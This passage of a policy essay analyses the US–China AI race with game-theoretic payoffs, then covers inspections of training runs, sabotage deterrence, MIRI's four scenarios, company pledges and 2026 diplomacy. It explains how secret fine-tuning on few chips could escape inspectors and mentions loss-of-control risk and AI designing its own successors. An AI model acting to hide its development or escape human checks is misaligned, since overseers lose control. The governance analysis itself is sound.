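Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is more than one ninth, so a government would need only about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too.

The same calculation with RAND's formulas shows that holding back is better when

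*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

If the gain from hurrying is 2 and the loss is 4, a government has to be more than 50 per cent sure. If the loss is 20, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If the loss is 1, the formula gives 200 per cent, so no amount of trust would be enough.

Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it regards as no better than extinction. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build, because building carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

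Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and a coup to the 10 per cent. If those brought the total risk of building to 40 per cent, being 60 per cent sure that China would hold back would be enough. The trust a government needs therefore depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks its own project would be, and it can learn about that without its rival's help.

RAND's model also assumes that two hurrying countries create no more danger than one. If a second project added its own risk of an accident, as separate projects probably would, a country might do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to hurry.

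### Catching a cheat in time

Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and hurrying does not change the probability. In one version, both countries keep to the normal pace unless one catches the other hurrying, in which case both hurry from then on.

A government that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival notices and responds, but it exposes itself to the danger no matter when AGI arrives. With the numbers in the first table, and ignoring any profits made before AGI arrives, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival reacts. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a year, the government would have to hide its cheating for more than six and a half years. At 40 per cent a year, it would have to hide it for about 16 months.

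A prisoner's dilemma doesn't rule out restraint between governments that can monitor each other. But inspections that work while AGI seems distant may be too slow once it seems close. Restraint is also easier to maintain if a careful pace is profitable before AGI arrives, and harder if customers reward whoever moves fastest.

### What inspectors would have to find

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that develop their own successors, takes nearly the opposite view and calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both have a point, since it is hard to hide a large data centre but not to hide what its chips are doing.

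Inspectors looking for a large training run could start with chips. Governments would declare every site with more than an agreed number of chips, and inspectors would compare the declared total with sales records to look for missing chips. They would also need logs or tamper-resistant meters at the declared sites to tell whether thousands of chips were working together for weeks on one model. Katzke and Futerman also suggest whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. They concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites.

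An agency that adapts an existing model leaves far fewer traces than one that trains its own. Suppose a large training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, and fine-tuning the finished model takes a hundredth as much computation. A thousand chips could do the fine-tuning in the same time. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the training run draws 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and the fine-tuning draws 1.4 megawatts, which a large office building might use. Running the model for a few dozen analysts might take a single rack of chips in a building the agency already owns.

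To find such a project, inspectors would have to enter classified sites and see which models were there and what the agency had trained them on. The training material would show whose messages the agency intercepts and which foreign systems it can break into. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they weaken its defences.

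Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could avoid the problem, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on it. Their argument was more plausible in 2024. By late 2026, the NSA was using versions of models that companies also sold to ordinary customers, and a small amount of secret training could turn one of those models into a much better hacking tool.

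Inspections can be useful even if they miss some violations. Suppose a government starts out 50 per cent sure that its rival is complying, and an inspection has an 80 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run and never raises a false alarm. A clean report makes the government 83 per cent sure, and a second, independent one makes it 96 per cent sure. But if an inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of finding secret fine-tuning, a clean report raises the government's confidence from 50 to only 53 per cent.

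A treaty could still restrain agencies indirectly. An agency that only fine-tunes needs a capable model to start from, so limiting large training runs at companies would also limit the models available to it. It could go on improving the models it already had, but probably more slowly than if companies kept supplying better ones.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project. It could begin with spying and covert hacking to spoil the training runs, and go as far as bombing the data centres. Since each side would know this, neither would try to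 dominate. The three authors thought the great powers were already roughly in this position, because AI projects are so easy to attack.

Threats are attractive because they can change the payoffs without requiring any trust. In the first payoff table, a country that hurries while its rival is patient gets 7. If it expected sabotage to reduce that to 5, it would do better to be patient too, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

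But deterrence works only if rivals can see the project and damage it, so it wouldn't work against an agency project that stayed secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a project's security would have to keep out terrorists yet be weak enough for foreign states to look inside and interfere. Deterrence would also reward governments for hiding their projects better. If an agency were fine-tuning a model on a thousand chips, its rivals would have almost nothing to see or bomb.

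Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Here a state has to strike first, at a country that has not attacked it, based on a guess about how close an AI system is to being dangerous. If it waits too long, the system may be able to defend itself, but striking too soon may start a war over a system that posed no threat. Katzke and Futerman fear that a government would persuade itself that a limited strike would not escalate.

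Sabotage might also happen without deterring anyone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions, beginning with a game in which each country chooses only once. In that game, cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but they sabotage each other.

### MIRI's four scenarios

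MIRI's team compared a world of mutual sabotage with three alternatives. In one, governments build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it. In another, the US government races to develop advanced AI and take control of it worldwide. In the third, light regulation continues, with companies in the lead. The team rated the danger of all four as follows, where "lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome such as a permanent global dictatorship.

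| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of a group that favours a halt and thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Someone who expected AI to be easy to control would change most of the first column. The low ratings for a halt also assume that the halt works. If one agency kept going in secret, the world would face many of the dangers of a national project, with fewer people watching for them. The group acknowledges that a halt would be hard to carry out and is not a complete strategy, since it might take decades of research to make resuming safe.

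The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because a government that doubts the danger can still want the ability to stop, just as it might want a fire brigade without expecting a fire. Employees of AI companies made a similar case in 2026.

### Offers from the companies

Anthropic made a conditional offer in its June essay. The company reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its systems, and warned that AI might later design its successors without people. It thought slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. But it wrote that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change who was in front. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which gives this view some support.

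Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to accept the same conditions. It would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The company's stated preferences were those of a player in a trust dilemma, but it was less trusting of others and warned that the incentive to "defect quietly" would be enormous.

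The offer binds nobody, including Anthropic, which stated only an expectation. It also depends on developers being able to check one another. A security agency with a secret model would be outside the arrangement, but it could be the kind of hidden competitor that Anthropic wants to rule out before it stops.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government's help with a plan for slowing AI down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces the text, which had 1,224 signatures. The letter asks the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone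 to slow down yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. By an outside count soon after publication, the signatories included about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Sam Altman told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

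Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter's wording was too mild. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and announce that it could greatly improve people's journeys. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought fewer people would have signed it if the language had been stronger.

The letter doesn't commit its signatories or their employers to anything, but its request to the government is sensible because companies can't easily organise a slowdown themselves. One OpenAI signatory noted that a joint slowdown would raise antitrust problems, since the law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. The letter could affect security agencies only indirectly, because a government that helped to invent ways of checking AI projects would still have to decide whether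 to let foreigners use them on its own projects.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. The accord sets out four layers of checks for companies: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

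Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, welcomed it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is not conditional restraint, because the companies did not agree to slow down and their promises don't depend on what foreign rivals do. Its checks could make the models that agencies buy somewhat safer. But the commitments apply to the companies, so an agency could fine-tune a model after delivery and none of the four layers would cover that work.

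### Talks between governments

Five days earlier, Xi Jinping had urged Trump at the White House to keep AI under human control, and Trump had resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). A channel lets governments warn each other about an accident, but it doesn't require either of them to limit or reveal anything. An agency's work would come up only if its own government chose to discuss it.

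The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But on 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

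Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is therefore a spoken promise with no known means of enforcement. It is broader but vaguer than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

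Of the American and Chinese steps in 2026, this one comes closest to covering agency projects, because it concerns what armed forces do. But it limits how they use AI, not what they build. An agency could train a secret model, however powerful, and still comply as long as a person approved each military decision. A system that writes a minister's intelligence assessments would also comply, even if a false assessment led her to put the army on alert.

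Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal binds nobody so far. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the relevant governments would take part in the talks. Applying disclosure and independent checks to intelligence agencies would be a big step for any of them, including Britain, whose agencies are exempt from some domestic safeguards.

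On 5 December the chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for crisis hotlines. The call creates no obligation, but it is notable because it came from the head of a security agency. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. A similar line could help if an agency's AI system broke into another country's networks by accident and the victim took it for an attack. But the government responsible would have to realise what had happened and be willing to admit within hours that it had a secret system.
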